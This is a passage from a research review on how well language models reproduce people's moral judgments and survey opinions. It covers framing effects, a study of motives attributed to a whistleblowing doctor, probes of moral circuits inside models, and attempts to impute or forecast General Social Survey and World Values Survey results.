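People's moral judgments also change with wording, and the evidence conflicts on whether models' judgments change less. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical paper, claims that leading models' judgments of new cases vary less with framing than those of typical human subjects. But Schröder and colleagues cite earlier work in which framing affected models more than people. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) defends the models' abilities but cites an experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted their moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

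Whether a model should give the same answer when irrelevant wording changes depends on what it is supposed to predict. If such changes sway people, a model that predicts their survey answers has to change its predictions with the wording to be accurate. A model that predicts what people would accept on reflection should mostly ignore the wording, since people who noticed that it had swayed them would probably want to correct for it.

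### The whistleblower's motives

People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (September 2026) used a story about a physician, Dr Schmitt, who bills an insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, to a regulator or to a national newspaper.

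The human ratings came from an earlier study with two samples. In one, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. In the other, 742 people read that they had heard about it some time later. Each person read one of the four endings and rated Dr Bauer's character and four possible motives from 1 to 6. The motives were duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a wish to harm the colleague.

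Wu and Dreher put the same questions to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. They collected 200 answers from each model for each ending, once with the smaller sample's wording and once with the larger sample's. Each prompt told the model to answer as a German of a given age, gender and student status, but these details barely affected the ratings. Wu and Dreher warn that collecting more answers from one model repeatedly samples a single system rather than adding respondents.

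The high correlations between people's and models' character ratings, 0.90 to 0.95, come from the first-hand version. The researchers caution that each correlation rests on only four averages, one for each ending. Two unrelated sets of four numbers, drawn at random from a normal distribution, will correlate above 0.90 one time in twenty. Llama-3.1 8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

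For this reason, Wu and Dreher give more weight to how far each rating changed between silence and any kind of disclosure. The changes below are in points and are for the first-hand version.

| What was rated | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
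| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought better of Dr Bauer for speaking up and attributed it to duty. They didn't see it as a sign of a greater wish to help others, and they became more suspicious that Dr Bauer wanted to hurt Dr Schmitt. Every model rated Dr Bauer as more eager to help after speaking up, and three of the five rated the wish to harm lower after disclosure than after silence. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove these differences, because the models changed their ratings of motives that people rated the same in both cases.

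The models also linked motives to character differently than people did. Among people, each extra point on the wish to harm went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, after accounting for the other motives and the ending. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a new version of the story revealed that Dr Bauer had wanted Dr Schmitt's job for years, a model that gives hostile motives too little weight might overestimate how well people think of Dr Bauer. Wu and Dreher did not test this, and even among people the link was weak.

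The study's findings are limited because it used a single story and many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum duty rating every time Dr Bauer reported to the hospital or the regulator, which makes the links between motives and character in its ratings hard to interpret.

The comparison between the two human samples is weaker still. People who read the second-hand version rated duty 0.34 points lower, while the models' ratings differed by less than 0.1. The researchers say this can't show that people are sensitive to the wording in a way the models aren't. One sample came from a university mailing list and a magazine's website, the other from an online panel, and their average ages were 34 and 49. The difference in recruitment or age could explain the gap.

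### Good deeds and good sentences

A model could also predict moral verdicts from a general sense of good and bad rather than a specifically moral one. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, then made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. One group of people rated how moral the acts were and another rated the grammar. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.05, so people did distinguish morality from grammar.

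The models' moral ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.91 for Gemma-2 9B, 0.97 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.98 for Gemma-3 27B), and bad grammar had almost no effect on them. But the models also tended to rate grammar higher when the act described was more moral. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children a −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about paying for clean water a 9.29. Across all 68 sentences, its grammar ratings correlated with people's *moral* ratings at more than 0.4.

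Morality also affected some models' ratings of price. In another set of sentences, the acts took place near an object such as a watch or a clock, and the models rated the object's value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings followed the morality of the act much more closely (0.73) than the object's retail price (0.24). GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model from March 2026, rated grammar well, but its price ratings correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.46. Cho and colleagues did not find this confusion in the large closed models.

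They then looked for its cause inside the smaller open models. They compared a model's internal activity on sentences about good and bad acts and found a direction that separates the two. Reversing this direction while the model rated grammar brought its ratings closer to people's. In the best case, the same intervention raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the grammar and price ratings. Versions of the models without instruction training had the same internal overlap, so training on human feedback is not needed to produce it.

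The moral ratings can still be accurate, but these results show that a model can reach a moral correlation of 0.97 without reliably distinguishing one kind of goodness from another. For acts as extreme as donating a kidney or selling fake medicine, a general good-or-bad signal would be enough to predict people's verdicts, but it wouldn't show why they approve or disapprove.

### What the internal components respond to

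Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied this possibility more directly in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", some of its internal components influence the choice. Those components might respond to moral content, to any standard for judging conduct, or just to the word "morally".

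To tell these apart, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve norms that aren't moral, contrasting greeting the host at a party with avoiding them, or checking a surprising statistic with trusting it. A third kind describes better and worse things, such as harvests, without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They showed each phrase, with and without "morally", to seven open base models and their instruction-trained versions. These 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

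The study focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current word. The researchers used an earlier set of moral pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral judgment. They then ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how much the answer changed.

On the new pairs, these heads were not specific to morality. When the prompt contained "morally", their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90). Disabling them removed about 23% of a typical model's preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 28% in the other pairs. On ETHICS, the benchmark of nearly unanimous verdicts, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of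 the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

When the wording left out "morally", the ten heads played just as large a part when something good or bad happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. They are therefore better described as components for evaluating things in general than for judging conduct.

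Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal activity. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active for descriptive phrases that ended in "is morally", such as one about a harvest after steady rain, as for moral phrases. But the features captured little of the difference between paired moral and descriptive phrases, so they may have missed moral information that the model holds.

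When the models were asked to complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. But this information about which standard applied had little effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11%, and affected other preferences less or not at all. The models could mostly identify a question as moral, but their answers depended largely on components used for every kind of evaluation.

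This does not show that the models judge differently from people. Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate human capacity or one use of a general capacity for evaluation, and Liga and colleagues take no side. The models' answers also show some sensitivity to a morally relevant distinction, who bears the risk. Some pairs of cases differed only in this respect, such as not fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference for the better act was stronger when others were at risk, and in no combination was it weaker.

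All the models were small, and they completed short phrases instead of explaining a judgment in conversation. The study still shows that a component that drives moral answers does not necessarily represent moral reasons.

### Whether verdicts can establish competence

Many different rules can produce the same verdicts, which is a problem for all these experiments. A rule against humiliation and a rule against cutting off an elder's beard give the same verdict on the original scenario. Only a case where the two rules give different verdicts, such as the shave, can show which one a model follows, no matter how many other cases it is tested on.

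*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that this research rarely goes further than verdicts. All but one of the papers asked models for verdicts, and 75% compared the answers with a reference standard. About half asked for justifications. A third tested whether models pick out the morally relevant facts, and only three tested whether a model recognizes that it needs more information.

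They also object to the usual tests because reasonable people can disagree about a moral question, so a model that departs from the reference answer is not necessarily mistaken. They add that nearly all the tests use scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, and noticing those facts is a large part of moral skill.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested the second objection in *Discerning What Matters*. On standard scenarios, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-experts on four of five dimensions of moral competence, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. After comparing the two sets of scenarios, they concluded that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

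In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. They regard evidence of competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that we usually treat people's good judgments as signs of understanding because human competence explains human performance, and that this inference doesn't carry over to a language model.

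*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports, contrary to the sceptics, that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. If that holds up, the failures on reworded and cluttered scenarios may be due more to the particular models and tests than to a weakness of language models in general. The sceptics' objection also has less force when the aim is only to predict current opinion, though the beard scenario shows how predictions made without the reasons can fail when the cases change. It has more force when the aim is to predict what people would endorse on reflection. Reflection works by testing reasons, so a model that has people's verdicts without their reasons has little basis for predicting how they would revise those verdicts.

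*Artificial Persons*, which takes a favourable view of models' abilities, acknowledges that their written reasoning doesn't always cause what they go on to do, so asking a model to explain itself doesn't settle the question. A stated reason is still useful because researchers can test it. If a model says that cutting off the elder's beard is wrong because it humiliates him, they can remove the humiliation from the case and see whether the verdict changes.

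## Predicting survey answers across groups and years

Large opinion surveys record how a population divides over a question, and the longest-running ones have repeated some questions for decades. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a language model can predict how widely people disagree and how their views changed.

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both from 2023, are widely used tests of this kind. OpinionQA contains about 500 questions on disputed subjects from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults. GlobalOpinionQA draws on Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. According to Suh and colleagues, early studies found that models without special training answered like wealthy and educated Americans. Researchers now usually tell the model which group's answers to predict.

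### How Americans' answers are spread

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with answers to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. It used 84 policy questions, on subjects from abortion to foreign relations, and sorted the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question.

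The researchers got predictions in two ways. They had the model answer as one member of the group and give a reason for its choice, and repeated this 20 times. They also asked it directly what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

The stated percentages were closer to the real distribution in 77% of the combinations. Their average Wasserstein distance was 0.09, roughly half that of the simulated individuals, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible miss. On a question with two answers, a distance of 0.09 means missing the split by 9 percentage points.

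The simulated individuals did badly because their answers were too similar. For many combinations, all 20 gave the same answer. If the model had drawn answers at random from a group split 60 to 40, all 20 would have matched about once in 27,000 trials. The model instead kept choosing the answer it rated most likely for that kind of person, which can turn a 60% majority into a unanimous one. The stated percentages spread opinion slightly too widely, but this error was a tenth as large. Where a group was almost unanimous, the simulated individuals were sometimes more accurate than the stated percentages.

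A poll of simulated people could therefore make a divided country look united on a moral question. Other studies have found the same problem as Gong and colleagues. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), these studies found that simulated samples can match human averages while varying too little, and that models' answers to the World Values Survey also vary too little and have a bias that changes from topic to topic.

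GPT-4o-mini predicted the average answer best for moderates. Its errors grew towards both ends of the political spectrum and were largest for people who call themselves very conservative. Race and gender made little difference to overall accuracy. The model also seemed to do better on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender than on other subjects, though Gong and colleagues inferred this from the wording of the questions.

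The errors were also partly predictable. On questions not used to fit it, a regression that used only the wording, the group and the form of the prompt explained about 53% of the variation in the distance between predicted and actual answers. A user who asks a model for percentages can therefore get some idea of which ones to distrust. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals.

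The survey's results came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so the training data may include summaries of the results. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Moral questions across countries

Policy questions only partly overlap with moral ones. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used two surveys with direct questions about morality. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2020, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 kinds of conduct are, including divorce, euthanasia, cheating on taxes and political violence. In a 2013 Pew survey, people in 39 countries classified eight behaviours as morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

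The researchers averaged each country's answers on each issue and scaled the averages from −1 to 1. To score an open model, they compared the probabilities it assigned to two versions of a sentence, such as "In [country], divorce is ethical" and "In [country], divorce is unethical". They used five pairs of moral terms. They couldn't get these probabilities from OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a number from −1 to 1. Some of the correlations with the surveys appear below.

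| Model | How the researchers got its scores | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Asked for a number | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Asked for a number | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Asked for a number | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | Sentence probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Falcon 40B (instruction-trained) | Sentence probabilities | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (instruction-trained) | Sentence probabilities | 0.04 | −0.04 |
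| Llama-2 70B | Sentence probabilities | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Size didn't guarantee a good match, since Gemma has 9 billion parameters and both Llama models have 70 billion. The scoring method may have mattered more. Sentence probabilities also depend on how common a word or phrase is, and in the work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, letter probabilities badly understated what GPT-4 could predict. A negative correlation for Llama-2 therefore doesn't show that it would get the world's moral opinions backwards if asked about them. All these models are well behind those of late 2026.

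No model matched opinion well in every country. For example, Falcon's scores matched opinion well in parts of the Middle East, while other models' scores differed from opinion there or elsewhere. Mohammadi and colleagues report that a model can match opinion in Western nations but differ sharply from it in communities that its training text covers poorly.

Even the high correlations are weak evidence that a model captures how countries differ. Suppose two countries both rate bribery at −0.9, but one rates divorce at 0.6 and the other at −0.2. A model that gives bribery −0.8 and divorce 0.3 in both countries gets a correlation of 0.89, although it predicts no difference between them. The correlation is high because the model's ratings reflect that people almost everywhere condemn bribery more than divorce. A correlation across issues within one country has the same weakness. Comparing countries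 on a single issue would be a better test of cultural knowledge.

The treatment of missing answers adds to the uncertainty. The researchers report coding refusals and "don't know" as 0 before averaging, on a World Values Survey scale that runs from 1 to 10, so a missing answer counted as harsher than the harshest real one. If a tenth of a country's respondents declined to answer and the others averaged 5, the country's average would fall to 4.5. Countries where people are reluctant to discuss an issue would then look more disapproving than they are.

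The errors by topic are also hard to interpret. Across the models, the average error was 0.95 for political violence, 0.92 for suicide and 0.84 for stealing property, compared with 0.39 for divorce and 0.36 for the death penalty. The large error for stealing is strange, because people in most countries condemn it. The researchers had stretched each open model's scores so that its lowest became −1 and its highest became 1, and a model's stretched score for "wrong" need not fall at the same point as people's. Some of the error may come from this rescaling rather than from a failure to understand other cultures.

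### Training models on survey results

Suh and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from fine-tuning, which suggests that some of these failures come from how models turn what they have learned into an answer. They trained each model to match its probabilities for the answer letters to the share of a named group that chose each answer. This teaches the model to reproduce the spread of people's answers, which training on only the most popular answer would not do.

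On OpinionQA, fine-tuning reduced Llama-3 70B's average Wasserstein distance from 0.138 to 0.094. Predicting an equal share for every answer would have scored 0.178. A second sample drawn from the same respondents would have scored about 0.031, which is roughly the best a model could be expected to do. Fine-tuning therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and that limit. The training questions all came from Pew, but the improvement was just as large on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

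Fine-tuning also made the predictions of a smaller model, Llama-2 7B, depend more on the group named in the prompt. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers. Before fine-tuning, the model's predictions didn't follow this pattern, so naming a level of education did little to steer them. The fine-tuned model reproduced the pattern for six levels of education, although its training data included only two of them.

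More data of the same kind would probably improve predictions only slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The researchers extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the practical limit.

All of this concerns opinion at one time. Suh and colleagues leave open whether models can faithfully capture opinion as it changes.

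### Filling in the General Social Survey

Even the best surveys have large gaps. The General Social Survey (GSS) has surveyed Americans since 1972, but it has asked 60% of its questions only once. Seven of its surveys from 2006 to 2018 used the same wording to ask whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, but the GSS has no answers to that wording from before 2006.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, set out to fill such gaps. The current version of their work covers 68,846 people, 3,699 questions and 33 surveys up to 2021. The researchers reduced every answer to agree or disagree. Their model represents the question, the respondent and the year by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar things close together. It makes a prediction as follows:

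1. Alpaca-7B, an open language model from 2023, reads the wording of the question, and a small added layer compresses its output to 50 numbers. Training adjusts this layer but leaves Alpaca unchanged.
2. Each respondent also has 50 numbers. They start out random, and training adjusts them until people with similar patterns of belief have similar numbers.
3. Each survey year has 50 numbers, which training adjusts in the same way.
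4. A network combines these 150 numbers and outputs the probability that this person agreed with this statement in this year.
5. The researchers average the probabilities over all respondents, using the survey's weights to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. After a small statistical correction, this gives the estimated share of Americans who agreed.

The network in the fourth step includes three "cross layers", each of which computes

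xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

Here x₀ is the original list of 150 numbers, xₗ is the list that enters the layer, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training sets the values in Wₗ and bₗ. Because the layer multiplies numbers instead of only adding them, the effect of the year can depend on the question and the person. For instance, a given year might raise predicted support for same-sex marriage more among liberals than among conservatives.

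In this system, the language model only supplies information about what the question means and which other questions resemble it. All of the system's information about particular people and years comes from the survey answers.

### Three prediction tasks

Kim and Lee tested the model on three tasks. For each task, they hid about a tenth of the data and trained the model on the rest. In missing data imputation, they hid some people's answers to a question but kept other people's answers from the same year in the training data. In retrodiction, they hid every answer to a question in a given year, as if the survey had not asked it that year. In unasked opinion prediction, they hid the answers to a question from every year, so the model had only the question's wording and people's answers to other questions.

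The table gives two measures of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a random person who agreed as more likely to agree than a random person who disagreed, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show how often the estimated share of Americans who agreed was close to the real share.

| Task | AUC for individuals | Estimates within 3 points | Estimates within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
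| Missing data imputation | 0.868 | 74.0% | 91.9% |
| Retrodiction | 0.862 | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Unasked opinion prediction | 0.701 | not given | 17.5% |

The paper gives more than one figure for retrodiction, including 0.829 in one comparison. By any of these figures, the model did much better when it had some answers to the same question from other years. For questions that were new to it, its estimates correlated with the real shares at 0.68, but only about a third came within 10 percentage points. Estimates like these can't replace a poll, but they may help a researcher choose which questions to ask.

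Prompting a larger model didn't help much. Given a person's demographics and their answers to the ten most closely related questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted 70% of unasked opinions in the 2018 survey, compared with 67% for the Alpaca-based model. The Alpaca-based model was more accurate on the other two tasks.

The model also predicted the answers of white, highly educated and strongly partisan respondents more accurately than those of racial minorities, people with little schooling and political independents. A statistical method that uses no text had similar gaps in accuracy, so Kim and Lee suspect that the gaps come less from the language model's training text than from how closely a person's opinions fit together. The model also underestimated the variety of opinion within most groups.

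Kim and Lee also ran a check that matters more for the study of moral change. They shuffled the embeddings for questions, respondents and years, one set at a time, to see how much retrodiction depended on each. Shuffling the questions reduced the AUC from 0.857 to 0.509, about the level of guessing, and shuffling the respondents reduced it to 0.720. Shuffling the years reduced it only to 0.849. The original AUC therefore depends mostly on information about the question and the respondent, and gives little evidence about whether the model can track change. The respondent embeddings may also carry some information about the year, because the survey draws new samples over time and training fits each respondent's embedding to the answers they gave when interviewed.

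### Why filling a gap is not forecasting

Success at retrodiction, or estimating past survey results, does not show that a model can predict future ones. Suppose that 25% of people in a country approved of some act in 1990, 35% in 2000 and 68% in 2020, and that researchers hide the figure for 2010. There are three simple ways to estimate the hidden figure.

Interpolation draws a line between the nearest known figures before and after 2010. Since 2010 is halfway between 2000 and 2020, the estimate is (35 + 68) / 2 = 51.5%. A straight-line forecast uses only figures from before 2010. Approval rose 10 points between 1990 and 2000, so the forecast adds another 10 and gives 45%. The persistence baseline repeats the last known figure, 35%.

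If the hidden figure is 50%, interpolation misses by 1.5 points, the straight line by 5 and persistence by 15. But nobody in 2010 could have made the interpolated estimate, because it depends on a survey from 2020. The table shows what would happen if the trend had reversed and approval in 2020 had been 30% instead.

| Method | Figures it uses | Estimate for 2010 if 2020 is 68% | Estimate for 2010 if 2020 is 30% |
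|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 2000 and 2020 | 51.5% | 32.5% |
| Straight-line forecast | 1990 and 2000 | 45% | 45% |
| Persistence | 2000 | 35% | 35% |

Only the interpolated estimate moves, because it already contains the later change. Interpolation may be excellent for reconstructing the past, but it can't show that a method would have predicted the change. Testing that requires predicting the 2020 figure from the 1990 and 2000 figures, which interpolation can't do. The straight line gives 55%, which is 13 points too low, and persistence is 33 points too low.

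In Kim and Lee's retrodiction tests, the average error was 3.4 percentage points when the hidden year fell between years in which the model had answers to the question ("interpolation"), as it did in about 68% of the 8,858 cases. The error was 4.6 points when the hidden year came before all of those years ("backcasting") and 4.9 points when it came after all of them ("forecasting"). Accuracy fell only slightly even when the nearest known answer was eight or more years away.

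The "forecasting" in these tests is much easier than predicting the future, because hiding one question from the 2010 survey leaves most of the same people's answers to other 2010 questions in the training data. If Americans had become more accepting of gay relationships by then, their answers to related questions would show it. Someone forecasting 2010 from 2000 would have no interviews from 2010.

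Kim and Lee checked in two ways whether the model relied on related questions that might reveal the answer. When they hid whole groups of related questions, the average error in retrodiction was 5.3 points. When they removed the 50 questions most closely correlated with the one about same-sex marriage, the model's ability to predict individuals' answers to it fell only slightly. These checks show that the model doesn't depend on a few near-duplicates, but the task still isn't a forecast, because the model has many other answers from the hidden year.

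### Comparison with trend lines

The estimated and real shares in retrodiction correlated at more than 0.98, but a forecast of no change could do the same. If the share who agree varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and opinion on a typical question moves by about 5 points in either direction between surveys, then repeating the previous figure for every question gives a correlation of 25 / √(25² + 5²) = 0.98. The correlation is high because some statements are much more popular than others, which hides any errors in predicting change.

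Kim and Lee compared their model with several kinds of trend line fitted to each question's known years, but not with the persistence baseline. The table shows the average error of their model and of the best trend line, in percentage points.

| Cases | Kim and Lee's model | Best trend line |
|---|---|---|
| All cases that the method can handle | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Questions with two known years | 4.7 | 5.5 |
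| Hidden year at least 3 years from a known one | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Questions on which opinion moved a lot | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Questions with one known year | 5.1 | none possible |

The comparison in the first row slightly favors the trend line, which needs at least two known years and so can't be used on the hardest questions. The model's advantage is on those questions, where it can use information from related questions. The two methods were nearly tied on questions where opinion moved a lot, which matter most for studying moral change.

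Kim and Lee also compared the model with other organisations' polls from the Roper Center's archive. For 624 combinations of question and year that the GSS had not covered, the model's estimates differed from these polls by 12.0 points on average. The GSS's own results differed from such polls by nearly as much, 11.2 points, in years when both included the same question. Differences between surveys are so large that this check could not detect a moderate error in the model.

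Individual cases are more encouraging. The model's estimates of support for same-sex marriage before 2006 follow the gradual rise in 16 outside polls from 1992 to 2015. The survey asked about busing Black and white children to each other's schools only until 1996, but the model's estimate for 2019 came close to a Gallup result from that year. However, the model had answers to many other questions from nearby years, and this one match could be luck.

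Alpaca's training text also postdates almost all the surveys, so its representation of a question may contain some hindsight. This matters less than it would for a model that states an answer directly, because Alpaca is used only to represent the question's wording. The more basic limitation is that the system learns which opinions occur together and how they have changed together. That can be enough to continue a trend in the answers or fill a gap in it, even if the system has not learned why people changed their minds.

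### Predicting the next survey wave

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, came closer to a forecast by withholding a whole survey wave from the models. They used World Values Survey data from the United States in 2006, 2011 and 2017, and from China in 2007, 2012 and 2018. They sorted respondents into 23 American and 28 Chinese groups by sex, age, education and income, and recorded the most common answer in each group. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the first two waves and had them predict the third.

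The researchers compared three methods. The simplest gave the model only the group and the question. The second added the group's answer from the previous survey and fine-tuned the model to predict the next answer. The third also added news events from the years between the surveys. It used the events closest in meaning to the value in question, such as security or religion, and a model estimated their influence on the group.

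On questions asked in all three waves, GLM4-9B scored 54% for the American groups with the simplest method, 76% with the previous answer and fine-tuning, and 80% when events were added. Qwen3-14B scored 60%, 71% and 82% for the Chinese groups with the same three methods. Scoring was by exact match on most questions, with partial credit for near misses on 1-to-10 scales.

These gains don't show that the models predicted change. The simplest method didn't include the previous answer, so a model that received it could improve greatly just by learning to copy it. In a test without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B's score for the American groups rose from 52% to 64% when it received the previous answer, and to only 67% when it also received the events. Pi and colleagues compare three methods, none of which is the persistence baseline.

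Recording only the most common answer makes it even harder to outperform a prediction of no change, because that prediction is correct whenever a group's most common answer stays the same. The method can therefore miss a large part of moral change. Also, only one of the ten question categories covered ethical values, and the main results do not separate those questions from ones about subjects such as happiness, security and politics.

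The models also came out years after the 2017 and 2018 surveys, so their original training text could include information from that period or later, even though the wave was hidden during fine-tuning.

### Predictions made before the answers exist

A brief search found no study that checked a language model's forecasts of moral survey answers against results from after its training data ended. Such studies may exist, but the better-known successes in predicting survey answers did not involve forecasts of this kind.

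Researchers have started to use suitable designs to study other subjects. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a comparison between models' answers and yearly surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025. It includes GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model's training data ends in 2021, which leaves several later surveys to predict. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes the problem of simulating how people change over time as unsolved, citing 2024 work on language models' weakness with time series and a 2020 paper on a contest to predict the lives of disadvantaged children. The contest was a different task from forecasting a population's opinions, and neither source provides much evidence about the models of late 2026.

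The safest way to rule out leakage is to record predictions before anyone has answered. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this with a yearly survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. They then had the simulated respondents answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, and later compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

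The predictions ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Two statistical baselines that used only the 2025 answers scored 0.22 and 0.19. On a scale from 0 to 1, half the predicted averages were within about 0.06 of the real ones. Some errors were large, though. The simulated residents' answers greatly overstated how often real residents went for walks, and put the share who had opened a window in the past day at 64%, compared with 37.5% in the real answers.

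The model also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from white residents (0.68). It did not predict which would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), but the survey was a poor test of this because most questions were about everyday local matters on which the two groups barely differed. The simulated answers again varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. Fine-tuning on earlier surveys helped the model rank the questions by how much answers would vary, but the model still underestimated the variance.

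The model can't have succeeded by memorising the results, because they did not exist yet. But Bafna and colleagues were predicting answers to new questions, most of which were not about morality. New questions have no earlier answers to compare with, so the study could not test whether the model predicts changes in opinion.

Researchers could apply the same procedure to moral questions that a survey already repeats, and compare the registered predictions with a forecast of no change and with a trend line. With samples as large as Baltimore's and opinion evenly split, sampling error alone gives the difference between two yearly results a standard error of about 2 points. If a population's views drift by 0.75 points a year, researchers would have to follow it for several years, or over many questions at once, to tell a good forecast from a forecast of no change.

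## Measuring moral change in dated text

Opinion polls cover less than a century, so no poll shows what share of Americans condemned slavery in 1850. To measure moral change over longer periods, researchers use collections of dated books, newspapers and records. The simplest method is to count words. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) reviews studies of this kind, which found that individualistic language became more prominent and moral language less so. But a word count doesn't show what writers thought of a subject, because slaveholders and abolitionists both wrote about slavery. Later methods examine the words that appear near mentions of the subject.

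### Distance from virtue and vice

In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2019) used word embeddings, vectors that place words with similar uses close together. Each decade from 1800 to 1999 had its own set of vectors, learned from short word sequences in books that Google digitized. "Slavery" therefore has one position among the words of the 1820s and another among those of the 1950s.

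To locate morality in this space, they used seed words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list based on a theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. They then classified other words at three levels:

1. Moral relevance is whether a word lies closer to the moral seed words or to a set of neutral words.
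2. Moral polarity is whether it lies closer to the virtue words or to the vice words.
3. Moral category is which of the ten halves of the five pairs it lies closest to.

The model behind their published curves averages the vectors of the seed words in each class to get a central point, μ. The probability that word q belongs to class c in decade t is

P(c | q, t) = exp(−‖q_t − μ_c,t‖) / Σₖ exp(−‖q_t − μ_k,t‖)

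where ‖q_t − μ_c,t‖ is the distance between the word and the centre of the class. With only two classes, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between two distances:

log [P(virtue) / P(vice)] = distance to vice − distance to virtue

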